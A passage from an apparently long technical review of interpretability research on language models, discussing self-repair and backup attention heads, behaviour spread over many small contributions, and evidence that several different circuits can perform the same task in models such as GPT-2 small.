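A unit with b = 0.5 and γ = −1 contributes −0.5 when the core is intact and +0.5 when the signal is gone, so a researcher who compared only these two states might conclude that it had switched on. At λ = 0.5, it contributes 0, whereas a backup with a switch would stay at its resting value until the signal fell below some level. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative γ counterweights. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of the unit's range.

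The same method was applied to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads that could be tested, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the units tested. It is weaker evidence that every backup opposed the right answer before the damage. A unit with b = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing while the core is intact and steadily more as the signal fades, so it is a dormant backup that responds gradually. Many of the counterweights in the four larger models did oppose the right answer before any damage. But the IOI backups that Gong and colleagues measured had a combined direct contribution of +0.57 at that stage, so at least some of them seem to have supported the answer weakly at first and more strongly later. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task in the larger models, and chose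 units whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may be different for other tasks or units.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia 410M one by one. As they did so, the backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero. They then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads responded to this cut, but the backup heads' average contribution stayed level or fell slightly. In this model, the backup heads seem to depend on a signal that reaches them through other components, while the copy-suppression heads respond directly to the retrieval heads' output.

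Gong and colleagues extended their work to twelve tests on four groups of heads with known roles, such as S-Inhibition and Induction Heads. They predicted that how much a component repairs the damage would track how much its ablation effect grows once the main group is removed. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of the 12 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A growing ablation effect is a useful clue to which components repair the damage, but it identifies them poorly outside the well-studied backups.

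### Why models repair themselves

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero during training and so favors networks that still work when parts of them fail. Dropout cannot be the whole cause, because the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it and still showed the Hydra effect. It may still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But unlike GPT-2, those models also use separate weights to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so we can't tell whether dropout explains the difference.

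Normalisation does cause some self-repair, but how much depends on the experiment. The estimate of around 30% comes from removing attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, but they reversed a signal instead of removing it, which need not shorten the residual stream. Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its original values for the IOI backups, and about 80% of the growth in the backups' ablation effects remained. Normalisation therefore cannot account for the IOI backups, but it may explain much of the apparent repair when the removed head is in the last layer, where few later components can compensate.

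Ordinary feedback between layers explains more of the evidence. A copy-suppression head corrects overconfident repetition in an undamaged model, and its self-repair is a by-product of that function. Rushing and Nanda suggest a similar account of the backup heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads can move a name to the output. Under this hypothesis, the first head to detect that the sentence needs a name moves it, and its output signals to later heads that this has been done. If researchers remove that head, the signal is absent and a later head moves the name.

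Some experiments support this hypothesis. The Backup Name Mover Heads sometimes move names on ordinary text with no ablation. They also start to move names on IOI prompts when they receive the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read. When Rushing and Nanda fed certain heads' outputs back into their own inputs, those heads contributed less, as if their work were already done. But Rushing and Nanda have the impression that Induction Heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not get repaired. They offer the hypothesis only as speculation, and only about some heads.

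### Do backups belong in the circuit?

Wang and colleagues included the eight backups in the IOI circuit to make it more complete. Gong and colleagues defend this choice in general terms, arguing that an explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how other components take over when part of the circuit fails. On this view, a circuit without backups gives wrong predictions about the effects of interventions, which a causal explanation is largely meant to predict.

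The argument for leaving backup heads out of the circuit depends on what the researchers want to explain. If they want to explain how GPT-2 small produced "Mary" on an ordinary run, a head that contributed nothing to that run is not part of the explanation, just as Billy's rock did not break the bottle if it arrived after the bottle had shattered. Rushing and Nanda add that some self-repair may be a side effect of the unnatural state that an ablation creates. A circuit that included such effects would partly describe the experiment rather than the model's ordinary computation.

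McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the components that compensate for its loss. The answer depends on the claim. An explanation of a particular output can omit a backup that is inactive in the intact network, but a prediction of whether deleting the Name Mover Heads will stop the model from naming Mary must include it. Few of the known compensating components are completely inactive before a deletion, however. Copy-suppression heads and counterweights that oppose the answer act in every ordinary run, so both the explanation and the prediction must include them. The Backup Name Mover Heads also contribute slightly before the deletion, so an explanation that omits them leaves out a small part of the computation.

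Researchers might be unable to find a completely dormant backup in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can match an irrelevant one in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can prevent self-repair by freezing all later components at their original outputs, which isolates the direct effect. This gives a stable measure of what a Name Mover Head writes to the logits, but it doesn't measure the effects that heads such as the S-Inhibition Heads have through other heads. Path patching lets the effect through only along chosen routes, so researchers must test each route separately and can miss one they didn't think of. Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the normalisation and avoiding zero ablation. These precautions are easy to take, but they don't prevent self-repair by backup components or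 copy suppression.

The alternative is to ablate groups of heads. Gong and colleagues remove a known group, such as the Name Mover Heads, and rank every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows. Across all pairs of a documented backup and another head, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. For the 141 remaining heads, it needs 284 evaluations of the model, far fewer than a search through combinations. But the method requires researchers to already know the main group. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%.

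They also added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups. This reduced the gap between how much the circuit lost and how much the model lost when the Name Mover Heads were removed, from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads ranked only by how much each mattered after the knockout reduced the gap to 0.18. But the effect of removing these heads on the model's output was much less similar to the effect of removing the documented backups than it was for the first ranking's heads. A circuit can therefore lose about as much as the model does when heads are removed, even if it contains the wrong heads.

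Removing more components also takes the model further from its normal operation, so a large drop may result from general disruption as well as lost backups. Gong and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each removal changed predictions on unrelated text.

Many circuit searches don't need these remedies, because self-repair is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda expect errors mainly for borderline components and for heads whose loss the model almost fully compensates for.

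## Behaviour that is the sum of many small contributions

Removing a single component often changes a model's output very little, for one of two reasons. If components are redundant, another can do the same job, so the score stays the same until the last one is removed, then drops sharply. If the computation is distributed, each component supplies a small part of the result that no other component replaces, so each removal lowers the score a little. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by removing more components. The keep and remove fractions used earlier to test circuits add up to more than 1 for redundant components and about 1 for a plain sum.

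### A sum of 100 components

Suppose that 100 components each add a fixed amount to the score. In one model the amounts fall as 1/rank, so the second component adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much, and so on. In another model all the amounts are equal. In the first model, the top n components recover

share(n) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100)

| Components kept | Amounts fall as 1/rank | Amounts are equal |
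|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% |
| 10 | 56% | 10% |
| 50 | 87% | 50% |
| 87 | 97% | 87% |

A paper could report an 87% circuit for either model. In the first, half of the components recover 87%, and the top ten alone recover 56%. In the second, recovering 87% takes 87 components, so the circuit is most of the model. We therefore learn more about the computation from the circuit size needed to reach a given percentage than from the percentage itself.

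Cut-offs widen the difference. A search that drops every component contributing less than 2% of the score would keep nine components in the first model and recover 55% of the score. In the second model it would keep none, even though all the components contribute equally.

### How a model looks up labels in its prompt

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces a behaviour in which some steps use a few attention heads and others use dozens. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Each prompt in the study gives up to twelve examples, which are short sentences of two classes, such as complaints and compliments, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label, such as "bar" or "foo". The model then has to label a new sentence. The study covers three models with three to four billion parameters.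 Unless another model is named, the figures below are for Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

The examples end up working as a memory:

1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label token after it. The vector at that token then holds both the label and the class that goes with it.
2. At the arrow after the new sentence, other heads compute the new sentence's class. Two of them carry 40% of the effect of changing it.
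3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the arrow to the labels with a matching class, and copy those labels.
4. Later heads and MLP blocks turn much of what the readers copied into logits.
5. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of whichever label came last.

The readers work properly only if some label has already occurred twice. Otherwise, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy little.

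Gao and Gao score each prompt by its margin, which for one-token labels is the logit difference between the right and wrong labels, measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right label over the wrong one by about 2.7. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, while a different sentence of the same class changed it by only 0.08 nats. Patching only the attention keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of the drop. Keys are the part of a token's representation that determines which heads attend to it. This is good evidence that the label tokens store the class of the sentence and that later heads use it to find the right label.

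### Readers and brakes

Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, about as much as the average margin on twelve-example prompts (0.68). Removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Removing 24 of the brakes raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it. The brakes seem to correct a bias in the readers, which attend somewhat more to recent examples. Without the brakes, the model leans towards the most recent label.

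In Llama 3.2 3B, a search that removes one head at a time would miss these groups almost entirely. Of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested, none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. But removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

The effect of removing a group is not simply the sum of its heads' separate effects, however. The 1.90 is probably more than the sum of the 24 separate effects, since only 17 heads of either kind exceeded 0.03. In two layers of Qwen, removing all the heads that Gao and Gao had not yet assigned a role worsened performance by 0.36 nats with one kind of label, although the separate effects of those heads almost cancelled out. Removing some of the heads helped when each was removed alone, but no longer helped once the others were gone. Distributed computation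 and self-repair can therefore occur in the same group of heads.

### The limit on each head's output

A reader's attention pattern weakly distinguishes the two classes, so Gao and Gao looked for another reason why the model uses so many heads. They found that no head added more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin. Six heads can therefore supply at most 1.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven.

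The bound is correct, but it requires only four heads for the average margin of 0.68 nats. It also requires only four for the 1.33-nat change in the margin when the new sentence changes class, because a head that goes from +0.2 to −0.2 contributes 0.4. In practice, 14 heads supplied half of that change and 46 supplied 80%. The bound also covers only what heads write directly to the logits. The readers' layers wrote 0.36 of the 1.33 nats and the last six layers wrote 1.12, while the late MLP blocks moved the margin in the opposite direction.

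Most of the readers' influence is indirect. Gao and Gao compared a prompt with a copy in which one sentence was changed to the other class, which lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Patching the outputs of twenty readers from the copy into the original lowered it by 1.08 nats, so 60% of the change passes through those twenty heads. When they also held the inputs to the late heads and MLP blocks at their original values, the patch lowered the margin by only 0.39 nats. In Llama, about half of the change in margin passed through the readers, and in the third model, SmolLM3-3B, all of it did.

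If the model needed so many readers only because each has limited output, a few readers with larger outputs should be able to replace the rest. Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. When they then multiplied the output of the remaining three by four, the margin was still 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse. They conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. Very large outputs may also disrupt later layers, but in the intact model, doubling the output of the same three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats, and multiplying it by four still helped.

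### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Gao and Gao also applied Wang and colleagues' three criteria. To test faithfulness, they kept the heads they had identified and the late MLP blocks, and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. All other positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model uses its memory of labels but not how it builds that memory.

Whether the test worked depended on the values used to replace the other heads' outputs. With average outputs from ordinary text, keeping the 67 heads first identified gave a score of −0.79, compared with −0.83 for a random set of the same size and −0.82 for no heads. These averages were about 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages over the experiment's own prompts, so replacing the outputs of a thousand heads with them put the late layers in a state where no set of heads could work.

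Values from another prompt with the same two labels gave more informative results. The scores below are in nats, and the named sets include heads added in later searches.

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Labels such as "zorp" | Labels such as "foo" |
|---|---|---|
| All heads (whole model) | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| No heads | 0.19 | −0.14 |
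| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

The 79 heads recover 59% of the margin with one kind of label and 49% with the other. When the replacement values are averages, they recover 77% and 60%. An earlier version of the test made the circuit look much better because it took replacement values from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The replaced heads could still supply evidence for the right answer. With labels such as "foo", the 79 heads appeared to beat the whole model by 0.49 nats, but in the corrected test they score 0.28 nats below it.

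The 189-head circuit recovers more than 200% because the later-layer heads it leaves out lower the score on balance. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the score. It is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition, because the omitted later-layer heads are part of how the model arrives at its normal score. Even with nothing removed from either, the circuit and the model differ by 1.26 and 0.89 nats, more than twice the gap for the smaller set of heads.

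Gao and Gao say their account fails minimality because no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model. But Wang and colleagues' minimality test allows researchers to remove other heads first. Gao and Gao did not run that version, which many of the readers might pass.

### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

Earlier work on arithmetic had also found many small contributions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They first found a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks with an average faithfulness of 0.96. They measured faithfulness by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit, so a score below 1 on a prompt means the circuit ranked another token first.

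Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons in the later MLP blocks. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Most responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to a particular remainder after division. For 226 − 68, the logit of 158 gets a small increase from each rule that 158 satisfies and ends up highest, although no single rule determines the answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

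Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule applies to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because the other rules still favoured the right answer. The model's mistakes are also consistent with its answer depending on the rules' combined effect. Prompts it answered wrongly activated more of these rules on average, but the neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit.

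*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some of these rules are fragments of circuits for individual digits. For example, a neuron that responds to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be tracking the last digit. The evidence is a small exploratory analysis that the paper describes as preliminary.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a more compact mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP block, help add numbers, hours, months and weekdays. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. The neurons form groups that respond to the sum at different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10. A group with period 10 responds similarly to 4, 14 and 24, so the model needs other groups to determine which of these is the answer.

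The result still depends on adding partial cues, but the cues now look like parts of a common code for numbers. This finding does not refute the earlier bag-of-heuristics account, which covers four operations and 16 layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied addition in one layer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still builds on the earlier account.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that small groups of neurons carry many other behaviours too. In a first test, a gradient-based ranking that needs little compute recovered 17 of the 28 neurons on addition prompts. The hypothesis is separate from the question of whether finer units generally make computation look more concentrated.

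### Factual recall as a sum of separate routes

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia 2.8B completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". They do so even when the prompt asks for something else.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries, whatever the subject.
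- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP blocks raise many countries at once.

"Italy" is the only answer that both the subject heads and the relation heads promote. Suppose the subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Rome" and "Italy", and the relation heads add 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has a logit of 6 and the other two have 3, which makes "Italy" about 20 times as probable as either.

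Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components independently raise the right answer's score, if those components favour noticeably different sets of answers, and if their combined contributions favour the right answer even where some components alone would favour another. The second condition excludes identical copies, so a hundred copies of one head that each add 1% of the score would be distributed but not additive in this sense.

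One example is a model that adds up separate contributions to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 6 scores 0.5, 4 scores −0.5 and 5 scores −1.5, so only multiples of 6 come out positive.

The evidence comes from a small handwritten dataset, and a prompt counted as correct if the right answer had one of the ten highest logits. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

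Gao and Gao found a similar sum when they replaced the arbitrary labels with meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". The average margin was 5.40 nats with the correct words and 0.35 with the two words exchanged. Exchanging them reverses the influence of the words' meanings but not of the examples, so

part due to the examples = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.87

part due to the meanings = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.52

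The second part mostly bypasses the circuit that looks up labels. A researcher who tested only the correct words could overestimate the margin that circuit has to account for by nearly a factor of two.

### A few necessary connections in a large circuit

A small set of edges can be necessary even when the computation is spread over many. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compares sentence beginnings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should not. The smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. The circuit with the fewest edges, in GPT-2 small, had 1,342. Ablating only the twenty highest-ranked edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while ablating any of the other sets of twenty left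 it at 0.58 or higher.

Both results make sense if a few connections supply information to many later components. Suppose one connection feeds 100 components, each of which adds 1% of the score. Cutting the connection removes the whole score, so the connection is necessary, but recovering 85% of the score requires the connection and 85 of the components.

The study found signs of such an arrangement. The connection from the input to the first MLP block is among the most important, yet that block adds little directly to the preference for a person or a thing. Later MLP blocks add most of it. The prompts in each pair differ only in the verb, so some early connection has to carry the verb to the rest of the model. The twenty edges probably include many of the connections that do this, which would explain the damage even if the edges don't perform most of the later computation.

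### Why training might spread the work

None of these studies establishes why training produces distributed computation. Gao and Gao's explanation is that each head has limited output. They built a small transformer by hand and capped each reader's output, and its margin grew from 0.16 nats with one reader to 2.53 with twenty. When they trained another small transformer from scratch on a similar task, it reached margins near 10 nats with only one or two readers. A cap on output can therefore make many readers necessary, but the task does not require them. Output also depends on weights that are set in training, so the explanation does not show why large models learned heads with such small outputs. Amplifying three readers did not replace the rest either, so Gao and Gao say the reason training spread the work "remains open".

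Chughtai and colleagues speculate that several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one long one, because each takes fewer steps. Mistakes by individual circuits also matter little, provided that the right answer gets a much larger total. If "Rome" gains 3 and "Italy" gains 6, the support for "Rome" hardly affects the prediction. The results on facts and arithmetic fit this account. They show that models combine partly useful cues, but they don't show that training favours this for the reason proposed.

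Superposition is a third possible explanation for the spread. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using several neurons for each feature and each neuron for several features. Many of the arithmetic neurons follow more than one rule, as the hypothesis would predict. Nanda originally proposed factual recall as a setting for studying superposition across attention heads. But the experiments described here do not test whether superposition causes the spread.

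Some experimental evidence also suggests that computation works better when it is spread over layers. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao added information about a sentence's class to the label tokens on prompts where the model had failed to store it. Adding it all at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while dividing the same amount among four layers raised it by 0.56. With twice the amount, the gains were 0.20 and 0.69 nats. They suspect that each layer reworks what the previous one wrote, but they did not test this directly.

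### When a group of components counts as an explanation

Gao and Gao argue that a large group of heads can explain a step as well as a single head can, if its members respond to the same information and write the same kind of output. They recommend that researchers state whether a few or many components perform each step of a circuit. This seems reasonable, but the group's shared role has to be more specific than affecting the score. In any large model, removing some heads will raise the score and removing others will lower it, so sorting heads by the sign of their effect only restates the measurement and doesn't explain the mechanism.

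The readers' role does lead to predictions. If each reader divides its attention among the labels and everything else in the prompt, the share that goes to matching labels should be

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + s)

where N is the number of labels, n is the number that match, L is the head's preference for a match and s stands for everything else. Gao and Gao fitted L and s for each head on twelve-example prompts. The formula then predicted the head's attention on prompts with one example per class, with a median error of 0.07. On eighteen-example prompts, the error was 0.15, and the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of the heads. The total attention that a reader gives to matching labels turned out to be nearly fixed, so additional examples only divide it further.

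The readers also differ in ways that their shared role doesn't describe. Three amplified readers could not replace the other seventeen. Many more heads helped to copy meaningful words than arbitrary labels, although those heads attended to the prompt in much the same way in both cases. The term "reader" usefully describes what the group does, but it isn't enough to predict how much a given head will contribute on a new kind of prompt.

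Gao and Gao could not find a shared role for the heads in the first twenty layers. They tested 640 heads one at a time at the final arrow, and 636 of them each changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Adding the other four to the circuit did not close the gap. With labels such as "zorp", removing all the unnamed heads in these layers together reduced the margin by 0.29 nats, about a quarter of the whole model's margin. Gao and Gao can therefore measure what the heads contribute together, but they cannot explain what most of them do.

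## Different circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers who search for the circuit behind a behaviour usually assume that there is only one. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as the part of the model "responsible for" a behaviour, and some benchmarks score a search method by how closely its result matches a single known circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis and argues that it is false for language models. The main evidence is pairs of circuits that do the same task almost perfectly but share few edges.

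### A search that avoids earlier circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues adapted an existing search method called DiscoGP. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns a number l for every edge. A higher l makes the search more likely to keep the edge, and σ(l), a value between 0 and 1, stands for that likelihood. Training penalises wrong answers from the circuit, a large number of edges, and a complement that can still do the task. The new version adds a penalty for reusing the edges of an earlier circuit R:

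loss = L(wrong answers) + λ₁·L(size) + λ₂·L(complement) + λ₃·L(overlap)

L(overlap) = (sum of σ(l) over the edges in R) / (number of edges in the model)

The λs set the weight of each penalty. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if this reduces the other penalties by more than it adds.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search produced these two circuits, with every edge outside the circuit set to zero:

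| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name scores above the repeated one, so guessing gives 50%. The two circuits share 96 (4.1%) of the 2,351 edges that appear in either.

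Chen, Jin and colleagues found similar pairs of circuits for the docstring task and for several grammar tests, such as continuing "Margaret is describing" with "herself" rather than "himself". Every circuit scored at least 91%, and the overlaps ranged from 4.1% to 11%. Even without the new penalty, two IOI searches with different random starting values found circuits that overlapped by only 18.5%.

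They also ran the IOI search 20 times with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them, compared with 20 without the penalty. On Pythia 160M, 39 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, but average accuracy was only about 80%.

Other search methods are unstable too. The greedy algorithm by Conmy and colleagues returned different circuits when it examined the heads within each layer in a different order, although that order is arbitrary. A gradient-based method returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

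### What the overlap measures

The two circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but it is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of the same sizes would share. The overlap in components is much higher, at 64.2%, mainly because each circuit uses few of the model's edges but about 70% of its components.

An overlap percentage also counts every edge equally. The 11 edges common to the 20 IOI circuits scored over 90% when run alone, so the other 918 or so edges in an average circuit add less than ten percentage points. The circuits therefore differ mostly in edges that have little effect on accuracy. Chen, Jin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the extra edges may be noise.

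The 11 edges are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the searches do not converge on a common core. If each search kept a random 3% of the edges, there would be almost no chance that all 20 circuits shared even one. According to the same appendix, the shared edges could be seen as "highly robust or essentially indispensable", which is close to the view that the paper rejects.

### When adding components breaks a circuit

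Removing circuit A leaves more than 31,000 edges, including 1,193 of the 1,289 in circuit B. The remaining model's accuracy is 46.2%, even though B does the task perfectly on its own. Either B cannot work without the 96 edges it shares with A, or some of the other remaining edges interfere with it.

Interference would mean that a sufficient set of components can stop being sufficient when others are added. Suppose components a and b each add 2 to the logit difference and component c subtracts 3:

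| Components running | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 | Right |
| a only | 2 | Right |
| b only | 2 | Right |
| b and c | −1 | Wrong |
| a and c | −1 | Wrong |

Here a and b are separate circuits, each sufficient by itself. Removing either from the whole model makes the answer wrong, because the other alone cannot outweigh c. Measured by accuracy, two circuits with nothing in common can therefore each be both sufficient and necessary.

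The search also penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can do the task without it. The low accuracy without A or B is therefore partly a result of how the search chose them.

### A circuit with three edges

The other explanation, that the shared edges are vital, has direct support. Chen, Jin and colleagues tested smaller and smaller subsets of the 11 common edges and found a chain of three that scores 86.7% on IOI. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Deleting these three edges from the circuits they had found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When they barred the search from using the edges, it found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. All 20 circuits contain the chain. If A and B do too, this could explain why removing either one ruins the model's performance.

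Chen, Jin and colleagues nevertheless argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. The search found accurate circuits without them when it had to handle only one of the two name orders. They also cut the edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They do not explain why cutting one edge is harmless but cutting two ruins accuracy. The result concerns the whole model, because any single cut within the three-edge circuit breaks the only path from input to output. The pattern looks like a majority vote among the edges, which is odd for a chain. Once the link from the head to the output is cut, the head can affect the answer only through the few components after it. Yet also cutting the link from the first MLP block to the head lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%.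 The result needs an explanation, or at least a replication, before it can support a claim about how GPT-2 small works.

An accuracy of 31% is well below the roughly 50% that the damaged model would get by guessing if it had only lost the information needed for the task. It ranks the wrong name higher on about two thirds of the prompts, so something in the remaining model must be favouring the repeated name. This suggests that interference also plays a part.

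### Why a head that opposes the answer can produce it

Head 7 in layer 10 is the copy-suppression head described earlier, which Wang and colleagues classed as a Negative Name Mover Head. It lowers the logits of the names it attends to, so it seems a strange choice for a circuit that has to produce the right name.

The three-edge circuit may work by lowering each name's logit according to how often the name occurs. This is inferred from the wiring, and Chen, Jin and colleagues do not test it. A head has separate inputs for deciding where to attend and for what it copies from there, and the circuit supplies only the second. With the inputs that guide attention set to zero, the head should attend equally to every token so far, so each mention of a name should lower its logit. In the example sentence about Mary and John, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so if each mention lowers a name's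 logit by 1, "Mary" ends up 1 ahead.

If this is right, the circuit gets the answer by penalising repetition. In the whole model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely. One could test this explanation by checking the head's attention weights, or by adding a second mention of "Mary" to the prompts, which should remove the circuit's advantage.

Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish their circuits from backup heads by saying that the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. But running a circuit with everything else set to zero shows only what its edges can do in that condition. In a normal run, the edges may carry different signals with different effects.

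### Stricter tests find more similar circuits

Zero ablation takes the model far from its normal state, and circuits can score well on accuracy while behaving very differently from the model. Chen, Jin and colleagues varied both conditions on IOI. They ran the greedy algorithm with two kinds of ablation, and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, with two training goals.

| Method and condition | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit |
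|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Greedy, values from corrupted prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the right answer | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match all the model's predictions | 499 | 226 | 787 |

When ablation uses values from corrupted prompts, about half of an average greedy circuit appears in every run, compared with 14% under zero ablation. For Edge Pruning, matching the full output distribution raises this share from 11% to 45% and the overlap between the two least similar circuits from 0.064 to 0.340. On the docstring task, that overlap rises from 0.109 to 0.344.

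Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the higher figure is misleading because matching the whole vocabulary makes the search keep edges that have nothing to do with choosing between the names. This objection is fair if researchers only want to explain the choice of name. But a circuit trained only on the right answer can reach it by a different method from the model's, and the three-edge circuit may do this.

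In the previous section's model with 100 equal contributions, the overlap between circuits depends heavily on the criterion they must meet. If a circuit must recover 87% of the score, it needs 87 components, and any two such circuits share at least 74. If it only has to get the sign of the score right, one component is enough, and the model contains 100 circuits with no components in common.

### The subset-sum argument

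Chen, Jin and colleagues also try to prove that low-overlap circuits exist. Their argument treats a circuit's effect as a sum of contributions from its edges, and then counts how many different sums are possible:

1. Each edge adds a term to the residual stream, and cutting the edge removes that term. The proof leaves out normalisation.
2. Each edge's effect on the logits is approximately a fixed vector. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' vectors, with an error of at most η.
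3. Divide the space of possible sums into boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must fall in the same box, so their sums differ by at most δ.
4. If one box contains more circuits than could all overlap heavily with any one of them, it contains two with little overlap.
5. A circuit gives the same answer as the model if every logit changes by less than half the gap between the model's top two logits.

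For circuits with s edges, the number of boxes is at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where B is the largest effect an edge can have on any one logit and D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of logits measured on each.

The second premise is doubtful for sparse circuits, because an approximation that holds for small changes to a model may not hold after a search has cut more than 95% of the model's edges.

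The proof also has a gap between its third and fifth steps. Two circuits in the same box agree, but they could both be wrong. Concluding that both are faithful requires their logits to be close to the whole model's, which the proof assumes rather than derives.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each head and each MLP block as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. With one measurement per prompt and only ten boxes per measurement, 47 prompts give 10⁴⁷ boxes, so the count no longer guarantees that any two circuits share a box. Some may still do so, since real circuits are unlikely to spread evenly over the boxes. The argument makes it plausible that sums of many small contributions allow several circuits for the same behaviour, but it doesn't prove this for IOI.

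### Counting every explanation in a tiny network

A search can miss circuits, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. They ran each of its circuits as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

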